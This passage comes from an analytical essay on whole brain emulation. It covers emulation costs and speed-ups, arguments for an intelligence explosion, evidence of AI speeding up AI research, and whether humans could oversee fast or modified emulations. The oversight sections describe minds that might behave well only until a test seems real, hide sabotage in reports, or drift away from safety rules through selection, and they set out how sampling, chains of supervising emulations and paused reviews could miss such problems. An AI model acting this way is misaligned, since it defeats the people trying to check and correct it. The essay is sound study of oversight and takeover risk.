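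These figures compare the chips with other computers, not with a living fly. The model is also simple, with point neurons and synapses that never change. The design gives up capacity to gain speed. After merging synapses that joined the same two neurons, the team had about 15 million connections, or 1.25 million per chip. At that density, 170 trillion human synapses would take more than 100 million chips. Intel's larger Hala Point machine packs synapses much more tightly, but a human brain would still need about 1,300 such machines.

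Other specialised machines have run faster than real time, but only with small networks. A common test is a model of a small patch of cortex with about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. *Constructive community race* (2025), a paper about this benchmark, cites hardware that runs the model 20 times faster than real time and a communication design intended to reach 100 times. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons, so simulating one would take far more hardware, and signals would have further to travel.

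Purpose-built hardware could therefore plausibly raise the speed-up limit from below 10 to 100 or more. A speed-up of 1,000 would take a large and very compact machine that nobody has designed in detail. An emulation running only five times as fast as a person would still gain four years on its human rivals every year, but outpacing a whole profession would probably take many copies.

### What each copy would cost

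With event-driven computing, the number of chips depends mainly on how much memory the synapses need. Storing some of the numbers less precisely might reduce that memory from 5 petabytes to about 3.5, which would fill roughly 44,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Removing slightly more than half of the synapses, starting with the weakest, would cut that to about 20,000 chips. At a typical rent of $2 per chip per hour, running one emulation would cost $40,000 an hour.

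The saving from removing synapses is the least certain part of this estimate. Nobody has shown that a detailed model of a brain would still work without half its synapses, and the weakest ones might hold some of what the person had learned. Keeping them all would roughly double the price. If engineers could remove more, 10,000 chips might be enough, which would cost $20,000 an hour.

*AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of AI progress, implied that the world would have AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. At 20,000 per emulation, all of them together could run 2,000 emulations, if nobody used them for other AI. Suppose each ran at five times human speed, all day and every day. A week has 168 hours and a full-time worker does about 40, so the total would be:

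2,000 emulations × 5 × 168 ÷ 40 = 42,000 full-time workers

That is the staff of one large company, and even this total depends on reloading rested copies so that nobody stops working. If the emulations instead worked 12 hours of each day they experienced, as Hanson expects, they would do the work of 21,000 people.

A single emulation would cost about $350 million a year and do the work of at most 21 people. The table shows how far the cost would have to fall to match human pay, assuming the emulation works all the time.

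| Speed-up | Cost of one hour of its work | Fall needed to match a $200-an-hour expert | Fall needed to match a $25-an-hour worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | 200-fold | 1,600-fold |
| 5 | $8,000 | 40-fold | 320-fold |

The faster emulation costs less per hour of work because it uses the same 20,000 chips as the human-speed one. An emulation needs that much memory at any speed, and at human speed the processors would be idle most of the time. A government might still pay $8,000 an hour for a brilliant cryptographer in an emergency, but nobody would pay that for a contract lawyer. The fall in wages that Hanson describes could not begin at these prices.

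Computing will probably be much cheaper by the late 2040s, when Schons guesses the first human emulation will arrive. If the price of computing halved every two years until 2048, it would fall about 2,000-fold, and an hour of work at a speed-up of 5 would cost about $4. If it halved every four years, perhaps because memory improved more slowly than processors, it would fall 45-fold, and the same hour would cost about $180, slightly less than the $200 expert.

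The number of possible copies would grow as well. If world spending on AI chips stayed at its current level, those chips could run about 90,000 to 4 million emulations in 2048, which would do the work of roughly 2 million to 86 million people. The higher figure is more than Japan's workforce. Sotala uses the term "hardware overhang" for a situation like this, in which far more computing power is available than the first working emulation needs.

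Hanson argued in 1994 that delaying uploads would for this reason make their arrival more sudden, and that it would also favour the first few people uploaded. Cheap, fast hardware would let their copies gain a great deal of experience and fill many of the jobs before anyone else had been scanned.

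## Whether emulations could make themselves smarter

Speed and copying multiply abilities that a person already has. If Vinge was right that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would not add up to a human insight, there may be problems that no number of fast human minds could solve. Whoever ran an emulation could try to get past that limit by altering the emulated brain, improving the hardware and software it runs on, or having it design AI that is not copied from a brain. Only altering the brain would make the emulation itself smarter, but any of the three might feed an intelligence explosion, in which improved minds make further improvements to minds and progress accelerates sharply.

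### Altering the emulated brain

An emulated brain would be much easier to change than a living one. An engineer could make one class of synapses 5 per cent stronger, or slow the breakdown of a neuromodulator, and restore the saved copy if the result was bad. It would be harder to know what to change. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that changing one part breaks another. Natural selection never favoured brains that could be upgraded part by part.

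Salamon replies that evolution improved brains by trial and error, without any understanding of how they worked, and that engineers could do the same. They would copy an emulation, change each copy at random, test the copies, keep the best one and repeat. Once a version worked, they could put it on every machine they had. She includes experiments in education, in which engineers would vary what the copies learn rather than how they are wired. Schools already run such experiments, but they can't give the same child two different educations and compare the results.

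Engineers could search blindly for improvements without a theory of how the brain works, but they would have to run a great many tests. Suppose they make 1,000 random variants whose abilities follow a bell curve. The best will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average variant. But the average variant will be worse than the original, because most arbitrary changes to a working brain do harm. If the average variant is three standard deviations worse, the best one will beat the original by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Engineers could make smaller changes, which would do less damage, but each round of testing would then produce a smaller improvement.

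They would also have to work out which variant was best. Testing a variant on a puzzle takes an hour, but judging its research ability takes months. At the earlier estimate of $8,000 for an hour of an emulation's work, testing each variant for a month of its own time would cost $5.8 million. A round of 1,000 variants would cost $5.8 billion and occupy 20 million H100 chips for six days. If computing became 2,000 times cheaper by 2048, the same round would cost about $3 million, which many companies could afford.

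Shorter tests would save money but could select the wrong variant. If scores on a quick test had a correlation of only 0.5 with research ability, the top scorer would on average be 1.6 standard deviations better at research than the average variant. In the example above, that is still worse than the original. A variant could also score well because the change had altered what it wanted. And if emulations are conscious, many of the failures would be damaged people, so a careful laboratory might not search this way at all.

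Adding neurons would give the emulation more capacity, but someone would have to decide where to connect them. The emulation would then have to learn to use them, which it could do only if its plasticity worked. As in a growing child, the benefit might take years of the emulation's own time to appear, so engineers would wait a long time to find out whether an addition had worked.

People differ greatly in ability, although their brains follow the same general plan. Engineers who learned what causes these differences might raise an ordinary emulation to the level of the ablest person alive. But companies would probably upload very able people first, and nobody knows how much further their emulations could be improved.

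Researchers might eventually improve emulations by understanding how they work instead of by blind search. They could record every neuron in an emulation, silence any of them, and rerun the same minute of thought as often as they liked, none of which they can do with a living person. Chalmers suggests that brain simulations might greatly increase our understanding of cognition. Improving emulations this way would require a theory of intelligence, whereas the advantage Hanson saw in uploading was that it doesn't require one.

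### Improving the machine it runs on

Better hardware and software would make an emulation faster or cheaper to run without changing the mind. Engineers can easily measure success by running the old and new versions from the same saved state, checking that they behave alike, and comparing the time and cost. But software improvements run out sooner than hardware improvements. Event-driven computing, for example, could cut the arithmetic for the elaborate brain model by at most a factor of about 47, and engineers could make that saving only once.

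Hardware could in principle keep improving, and emulated engineers could help design it. Chalmers calls the result a "speed explosion" and traces the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. In a numerical version that Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in 1996, computing speed doubles after every two years of the designers' own time. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings follow.

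The sum works only if nothing but thinking takes time. If each generation of chips also takes a year to manufacture, ten doublings take 14 years instead of four. Every later doubling still takes at least a year, so progress settles into steady doubling, much like the history of computing so far. Signal delays would also make speed-ups much beyond 1,000-fold difficult for a large machine. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete.

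### Designing AI that is not copied from a brain

Emulated researchers could also design an artificial general intelligence instead of modifying their own brains. Salamon argues that if human researchers can design one, emulated humans can do so faster. Their employers could judge the new system by what it can do, without having to show that it resembles any person.

This work would stall when the researchers had more ideas than they could test. Testing ideas in AI means training models, which takes a lot of computing, and the emulations would need the same chips to run. At 20,000 H100s each, a team of 50 emulated researchers would occupy a million chips before running any experiments. If the team succeeded, the minds that went on to improve themselves would no longer be uploads, so people could no longer draw reassurance from the minds' human origins.

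### Chalmers's argument for an explosion

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. What he calls AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then has three premises, each of which holds only if no disaster or deliberate choice intervenes:

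1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon afterwards be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon afterwards be AI++.

"Soon" means within decades. Chalmers bases the first premise partly on brain emulation and partly on evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, he argues, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if improving it yields more intelligent systems. Machine learning is extendible, because researchers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. Biological reproduction is not, because getting better at it would not produce more intelligent children. Chalmers thinks emulation is not extendible either, because beyond a certain point a better emulation is only a more accurate copy of the same person. Emulation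 would therefore lead to AI+ only in combination with another method, such as altering the brain or having emulated researchers design a new kind of AI.

To defend the third premise, Chalmers applies Good's reasoning to one generation of machines after another. This requires what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the original system. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence levels off only 21 per cent above the starting point.

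Chalmers acknowledges that diminishing returns may be the most serious structural obstacle, but he expects the gains to grow if anything. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet that was enough to produce a computer rather than nothing important. But this is one comparison within the human range, at a time when mathematics and electronics had already prepared the ground for computers. It is weak evidence about the tenth generation of machines, and even weaker evidence about the 49th.

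Someone who doubts that intelligence is a single measurable thing can still accept a version of the argument. That version needs one ability that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming, and some link between that ability and others we care about, such as science or war. Chalmers considers the strength of that link an open question, but he thinks the most likely obstacle is that people or machines will choose not to continue. When he raised this with cadets at West Point, the consensus was that the American government would not stop the research, for fear that another country would succeed first.

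### How fast improvement could feed on itself

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An intelligence explosion requires optimisation power to keep growing faster than recalcitrance. Once a system does the research on itself, optimisation power grows with its intelligence, so the outcome depends on how recalcitrance changes.

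A simple equation puts the two together:

dI/dt = c × I^r

Here I is intelligence, dI/dt is how quickly it rises, c sets the initial pace, and r measures the returns to intelligence. Suppose the system's effort is proportional to its intelligence. If improvement stays equally difficult, r is 1, and a mind that became four times as intelligent would improve itself four times as fast. If difficulty rises with the square root of intelligence, r is 0.5, and that mind would improve itself twice as fast. If difficulty falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, r is 2, and it would improve itself 16 times as fast.

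In the table, I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year, so intelligence initially rises at 10 per cent a year in every case.

| Years | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | no finite value |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

With r at 2, the solution is I = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.1t), which grows without limit as t approaches ten years. No real mind would become infinitely intelligent, because the equation would no longer apply once energy, materials or the laws of physics limited growth. With r at 0.5, growth continues for ever, but its percentage rate keeps falling.

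After five years the three cases still look much alike, so a few years of data might not show which one the world was in. The value of r is an empirical question that no argument about the nature of intelligence can settle. It may differ between altering a brain and designing chips, or change as a system improves. The value of r also depends on the units. If the value of I doubles every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so one person could call the same history runaway growth and another could call it a straight line. Chalmers accepts that his argument would fail on some scales, and asks only for one that roughly fits what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

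### One project or a whole economy

Even if r is high, the growth could take place inside one project or across the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints their blog argument about this from late 2008. "Foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. Hanson also expected faster growth, but thought it would spread through an economy in which many firms traded with and copied one another.

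Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results secret, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built computer tools in the 1960s partly to help it build better ones. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights to work well, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

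Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project was "insufficiently recursive", a phrase he used in one of his titles. A computer mouse makes an engineer's work easier but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that rewrote its own program would be changing what produces its ideas. He thought a better comparison was the first human brains, which gave our species a lead that no other animal could close.

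Their disagreement about history was largely about how well people can keep secrets. Hanson pointed out that farming and industry had produced less lopsided results than earlier transitions, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily between competitors. He also thought one competitor would pull further ahead if success depended on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones.

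An emulation fits Yudkowsky's account better than Engelbart's tools do, because its owner could alter the brain that does the research. But if Salamon is right about the tangle, the improvements would probably be many and small, as Hanson expects. Leaks could also be sudden, because anyone who stole an improved emulation's file would get all the improvements at once without having to understand them, provided they had the 20,000 chips needed to run it.

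### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

According to *Summary*, an outline of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, Bostrom based his expectation that difficulty would fall on past improvements in hardware and software. He assumed that a system's ability doubles every 18 months. If people had put in constant effort, improvement must have become easier as systems improved. If the system then supplies the effort itself, r is 2.

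In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that assumptions like this one lack support. Computers became vastly more powerful over fifty years, but their intelligence grew much more slowly, which suggests that improving it was getting harder. Thorstad also cites an estimate that chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014 as the easier ideas ran out, so the industry had to do about eighteen times as much research to keep doubling the capacity of its chips every two years.

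That doesn't rule out an explosion. Doubling every two years for 43 years makes between 21 and 22 doublings, so each one took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before. If emulations did the research, each doubling would let the same budget run twice as many of them, or run them twice as fast. Research effort would grow by 100 per cent while difficulty grew by 14 per cent, so each doubling would come sooner than the last. In the growth equation, with computing power in place of intelligence, r would be about 1.8.

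However, the result is very sensitive to bottlenecks. The calculation assumes that chip research needs only researchers. Suppose that laboratories, equipment and experiments matter as much as researchers do, and that nobody adds any. Doubling the researchers then raises total effort by only 41 per cent. That still exceeds 14 per cent, and r is about 1.3. If extra researchers are no use without extra equipment, effort doesn't rise and r falls to about 0.8, so each doubling takes longer than the last. These are rough figures from one industry, but they suggest that Thorstad's evidence on diminishing returns matters less than whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of everything else.

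François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in a 2017 essay that self-improvement can't set off an intelligence explosion. He noted that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. The number of scientists and the money spent on science had grown exponentially, yet in his view progress had stayed roughly linear, because when one part of the system improves, another part limits the whole. He also doubted that a single brain could rapidly become far more intelligent on its own, since most human ability comes from a culture that billions of people built up.

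The second point is weaker against emulations, which would start with a human education and could work as a whole community. Copies of a few people would make a narrow community, but the argument doesn't require a single isolated mind. The first point is harder to answer. A defender can correctly say that the brains doing the science never improved, so the most important feedback loop was missing. But that doesn't show that smarter scientists would wait any less for a telescope, a clinical trial or a chip factory.

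### AI research at Anthropic

The nearest evidence about a closed loop comes from current AI, which now does much of the work of building its successors. METR, which evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

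METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

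METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that models from July may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

Some of the recent acceleration in AI may have causes other than this loop. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI progress had sped up, seemingly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A new method that works well can double the pace of progress without any feedback. METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

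The acceleration looks more dramatic when one asks how much faster the researchers must have worked. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. AI progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total to double.
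2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally and only labour increases, labour must rise by the square of three, which is nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes more labour still.

Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra puts the increase in labour at perhaps tenfold. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff suggest about twelvefold.

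Some data now bear on the economist's worry about bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thinks the first stage has turned out much stronger than he expected. On the second, a doubling of the pace without faster growth in compute rules out the view that extra labour alone is nearly useless, as in the lowest value of r in the chip example. But a shortage of computing could still slow progress later, and some algorithms may only work at scales that nobody can yet afford. He finds the third stage a little stronger than before and concludes that the process could go either way.

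Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed. He stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. But one year at double speed is a single observation, consistent with either a lasting shift to a faster but steady pace or the start of runaway acceleration.

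Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. A company that uses unreleased models to build better ones, and keeps its methods secret, looks much like UberTool in the 2008 debate. But if a few published details could help competitors catch up, its lead is also the kind Hanson expected leaks to erode.

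METR's figures are very weak evidence about altering an emulated brain. Anthropic can extend the method that produces its models by changing the algorithm, training a new model and scoring it on thousands of tasks within hours. An emulation has no training procedure that its owners designed, and nobody knows which changes would help. The benchmarks also measure well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the findings may not carry over to more complex work. An improved emulation would have to be good at open-ended research that lasts months.

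The figures are more useful for judging emulations that design other AI. Cotra compares a tenfold increase in labour to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, as an emulated researcher would at a speed-up of 10. On her assumptions, a whole laboratory of such researchers would only about double the pace of AI progress if it had no additional computing for experiments. At a speed-up of 100, algorithms would improve ten times as fast and overall progress would be about five and a half times as fast, until the easy ideas ran out.

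## Whether humans could still understand and check

The argument's fifth premise is that ordinary humans could not follow what fast, numerous or improved emulations were doing. Events might move too fast, there might be too much to read, the ideas might be too hard, or the minds might have become unfamiliar. Each problem has its own causes and possible remedies.

| What goes wrong | Main causes | What might help |
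|---|---|---|
| Events move too fast | speed | pausing or slowing the emulation |
| There is too much to read | copying, and speed | more readers, sampling, automatic checks |
| The ideas are too hard | self-modification, or long study at high speed | teaching, or testing results instead of following the reasons |
| The minds are unfamiliar | self-modification, isolation, selection among copies | comparison with earlier saved copies |

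A supervisor who falls behind an emulation only because it runs faster could later understand everything it had done, but might be too late to stop it.

Copying uploads would give human checkers more to read. Suppose 1,000 copies run at five times human speed, and each writes 1,000 words of reports per hour of its own time. Together they would produce five million words an hour. At 250 words a minute, 333 people would have to read around the clock, which would take about 1,400 staff working ordinary weeks. A large company could afford that, or it could read a sample. If 1 per cent of the reports hid something, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a habit of hiding things, but it would almost certainly miss a single act of sabotage hidden in one report in a million.

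An unmodified emulation has only human abilities, so a person could in principle learn anything it worked out. But at a speed-up of 100, it could do 40 years of study in under five months, and a human expert might need much of a career to catch up. If someone had improved the emulated brain, the expert might never understand some of its ideas, even after a lifetime of study.

People predict one another partly by assuming that others want roughly what they would want themselves. That works less well for a mind that someone has altered, or one that has spent centuries of subjective time among its copies. In *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Wiley (2019) describes a workshop where Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, suggested there might be an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that aren't quite human. He asked what would happen if losing part of its humanity gave an emulation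 some other advantage.

### Running a mind nobody can explain

If people can copy a brain the way programmers port software, as Hanson proposed, they might be unable to explain how the copy works even before anyone speeds it up or alters it. The computer could calculate every small step of a conversation without anyone knowing which cells held a particular memory or how the brain turned a worry into a decision.

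Eth (2017) argues in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that emulating a brain requires more detailed understanding of it, but less conceptual understanding, than building AI loosely based on the brain.

If the emulation refused an order, its makers could print a record of every pulse that came before the refusal, but they would learn almost nothing from it about why the emulation refused. They could test whether the emulation talked and learned like the original, but they couldn't show that it wasn't planning something, because they wouldn't know what a plan looks like in neurons.

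### Asking the emulation

Humans could still ask an emulation to explain itself. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that people might understand emulations better than other human-level AI because they have so much experience of human intelligence. Salamon calls emulations a "relatively known quantity". An emulated engineer could explain her designs in her original's language, and her old colleagues could judge whether the explanation sounded like her. Eth adds that psychology and psychiatry could help identify antisocial tendencies.

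Emulations would also allow tests that no psychiatrist can give a patient. Operators could restore the same saved copy 100 times and offer it a different temptation each time, without it remembering the earlier trials. Salamon imagines testing someone repeatedly this way before giving them a carefully defined role. But people often misjudge their own motives, and some lie well. A copy that suspected a test might behave well until it thought the situation was real.

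Language models are probably easier to examine than emulations. Operators could in principle record everything inside either kind of system, so the difference is mostly in practicality and price. Researchers have studied language models for years, and at the prices estimated earlier, asking a model thousands of questions costs less than running an emulation for an hour. Researchers can also change one part of the training, train another model and compare the two, whereas nobody could repeat the emulated engineer's childhood with one thing changed. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, which people can read even if it isn't a full account of what the model computed. Researchers who switched off parts of an emulation to learn what those parts do might also be hurting someone.

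People can examine a system and still be far from understanding it. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, calls current AI tools "quite opaque about their own problem-solving process", especially when companies keep their workings secret. Today's models are much easier to test than an emulation would be, but an unmodified emulation would have more familiar motives. Those motives might not stay familiar after many improvements. Salamon warns that edited brains "can become inhuman fast".

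### How an emulation's aims could change

Familiar motives can still be bad. People disagree about politics, money and religion, and need courts and locks to live together. As 80,000 Hours points out, humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel. Eth thinks the first uploads would probably be more ethical than average, because more people would want to upload someone better than themselves than someone worse. But he admits that unethical people might have the means to get themselves uploaded.

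Even a well-chosen person's emulation might undergo value drift, a gradual change in what a mind wants caused by its modification, copying or circumstances. Isolation from humans is one likely cause. An emulation running 100 times faster than a human would experience a weekly call from a human friend about once every two years. Its daily company would be other fast emulations, perhaps copies of itself, and its loyalties might shift to them.

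Power could have a similar effect. Many rulers have behaved worse once nobody could stop them, though it is often hard to tell whether power changed them or let them do what they had always wanted. Either way, someone's record as an employee is a poor guide to how their emulation would behave in charge of 10,000 copies of itself.

Copying a file repeatedly doesn't alter the mind stored in it. But the copies then have different experiences, and somebody chooses which of them to copy again. Suppose 1 per cent of an emulation's copies come to care less about safety rules and get 10 per cent more done as a result. Each week, their employer replaces the whole workforce with new copies, duplicating each worker in proportion to its output. After 49 weeks, most of the workforce is careless, even though the employer never intended this and no copy had to change its attitude after the first week.

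Eth expects this kind of selection to outweigh any early preference for ethical uploads. In a competitive economy like the one Hanson describes, employers would select, train and adjust emulations to increase profit. Salamon also warns that competition could erode values once engineers can produce job skills without the human traits that usually come with them.

Deliberately modifying an emulated brain adds a further risk. If each change had a 1 per cent chance of seriously altering the emulation's aims, the chance of this happening at least once in 100 changes would be 63 per cent. Eth replies that emulations would presumably avoid changes that might turn them into something they didn't want to be. Unlike a person, an emulation could also ask a saved copy of its earlier self to judge what it had become.

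The saved earlier self might object to changes that came only from learning, as a teenager might object to the adult they later become. It might also fail to follow the reasoning of a much more intelligent successor. Whoever controlled the saved copies could also use them to prevent legitimate changes of mind. Salamon jokes that "Big Brother" could keep rebooting people to stop their goals from changing.

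### Checking what nobody understands

People who cannot understand a mind may still be able to check its work. It can take years of computing to find the two large prime factors of a number, but only a moment to multiply them and confirm the answer. Mathematicians now check whole proofs in a similar way. Hales describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic, which in practice requires a computer (*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). Lean is a widely used program for this. In 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to check a complicated new proof, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

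On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code had no comments and that two days after its release nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof. An unpublished prose version ran to about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

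Mathematicians nevertheless know that the proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it the day after its release, having confirmed four things:

1. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Alpöge's code compiled without errors.
3. The theorem it proved was exactly the statement in Mathlib.
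4. Several independent checking programs accepted the proof, including two that come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Understanding the proof took longer. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a group at Anthropic working with Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines five days after the release, more than 200 times shorter than the original. By then, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The guide relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not itself prove.

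De Toffoli and Duede object in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a real proof has to give people insight. That is a serious complaint about the purpose of mathematics, but someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the check.

Lean can check a proof this well because it has an exact statement to compare it with. Even in mathematics, people have to make sure it is the right statement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, notes that three of the papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Of 290 results that did come with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise,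 but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have assumed that the main theorem had been checked.

Most of what people would want to check about an emulation cannot be stated exactly. Nobody can express in formal logic that a budget is fair or that an adviser is loyal. People can test other kinds of work by trying it, as they do with drugs and software, but tests designed to catch honest mistakes may miss a flaw hidden on purpose.

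People already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow. Few passengers understand how an aircraft works, but rival manufacturers, inspectors, courts and pilots have reasons to expose a dangerous aircraft. This protection depends on experts having different interests and blind spots. If the designer, the inspector and the judge were copies of one person, a second opinion would add very little. The protection also depends on someone finding mistakes while people can still correct them.

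### A conference with too much to read

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is already receiving papers that their authors may not understand. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers worry about the number of submissions, their quality, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results. The previous two conferences each received about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 has 1,665.

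STOC's committee has limited each author to five papers and asked for a video of an author explaining the work. The conference's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare their slides, but a person must give the talk, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. If the 99 committee members divided up all the videos, at 25 minutes each, every member would have to watch about seven hours. If submissions doubled five more times, every member would have to watch more than 220 hours.

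Tao expects similar backlogs throughout mathematics as AI produces proofs faster than people can check them, explain them and work them into textbooks. He also warns that AI can polish a proof too much. When human authors struggle with a step, they often leave signs, such as an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. An emulation might leave such signs too, unless someone had trained it to write smoother reports.

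The committee of STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, can reject a paper without understanding it. Humans could similarly keep control of emulations by refusing to act on anything that nobody had been able to check. They would lose some good work, and they would lose more as the emulations became more useful.

### Slower emulations and trusted copies

Humans might keep up better if emulations acted as go-betweens. A person could supervise an emulation running at 5 times human speed, which could supervise one running at 20 times, which could supervise one running at 100 times. No supervisor would have to oversee a mind more than five times faster than itself. But warnings about the fastest emulation would have to pass through each supervisor to reach the human. If the two supervising emulations and the human each recognised 90 per cent of the problems that reached them, the human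 would catch only 73 per cent of the problems with the fastest emulation.

The go-betweens would have to be copied accurately enough to keep their originals' judgement, and they would need a reason to side with humans rather than with other emulations. They should also come from different people, so that they don't all overlook the same things. Humans would need the power to replace them and a way to test them, such as planting known problems and seeing which ones they report.

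To limit value drift, humans could start each inspection with a fresh copy of someone they trusted. If the copy needed a month of its own time to learn about the work it was inspecting, the learning alone would cost about $5.8 million, as much as a month-long test of an altered brain. A fresh copy would be no cleverer than its original, so it could help humans check more work faster, but not check ideas beyond human ability. An improved copy might be able to check those ideas, but humans would then have to check it too.

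Alternatively, humans could pause the emulation while they review its work. Suppose it does 100 hours of work in one hour, and a person needs another hour to review that work. The emulation then waits half the time, so its overall speed falls from 100 to 50 times human speed. If the review takes ten hours, the overall speed falls to about 9 times human speed, and a competitor who skipped the reviews would get eleven times as much done.

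## How being outpaced could become a takeover

The argument's last premise is that ordinary humans would lose control. Humans would start out owning the computers, writing the laws and commanding the armies, so falling behind emulations, or failing to understand them, would not be enough to make humans lose control. Someone would have to take these powers from them, or they would have to give them up. They would have more time to prevent this if emulations arrived gradually.

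### Which technology arrives last

Emulation needs fast enough computers, a scanned brain, and a model that turns the scan into a working mind. If fast enough computers arrive last, the first emulations will be few, slow and expensive, and their number will grow only as computing gets cheaper. If scanning or modelling arrives last, computers may have been improving for decades by then. There could be far more computing power available than one emulation needs, which is called a hardware overhang, and whoever made the first emulation could run many at once.

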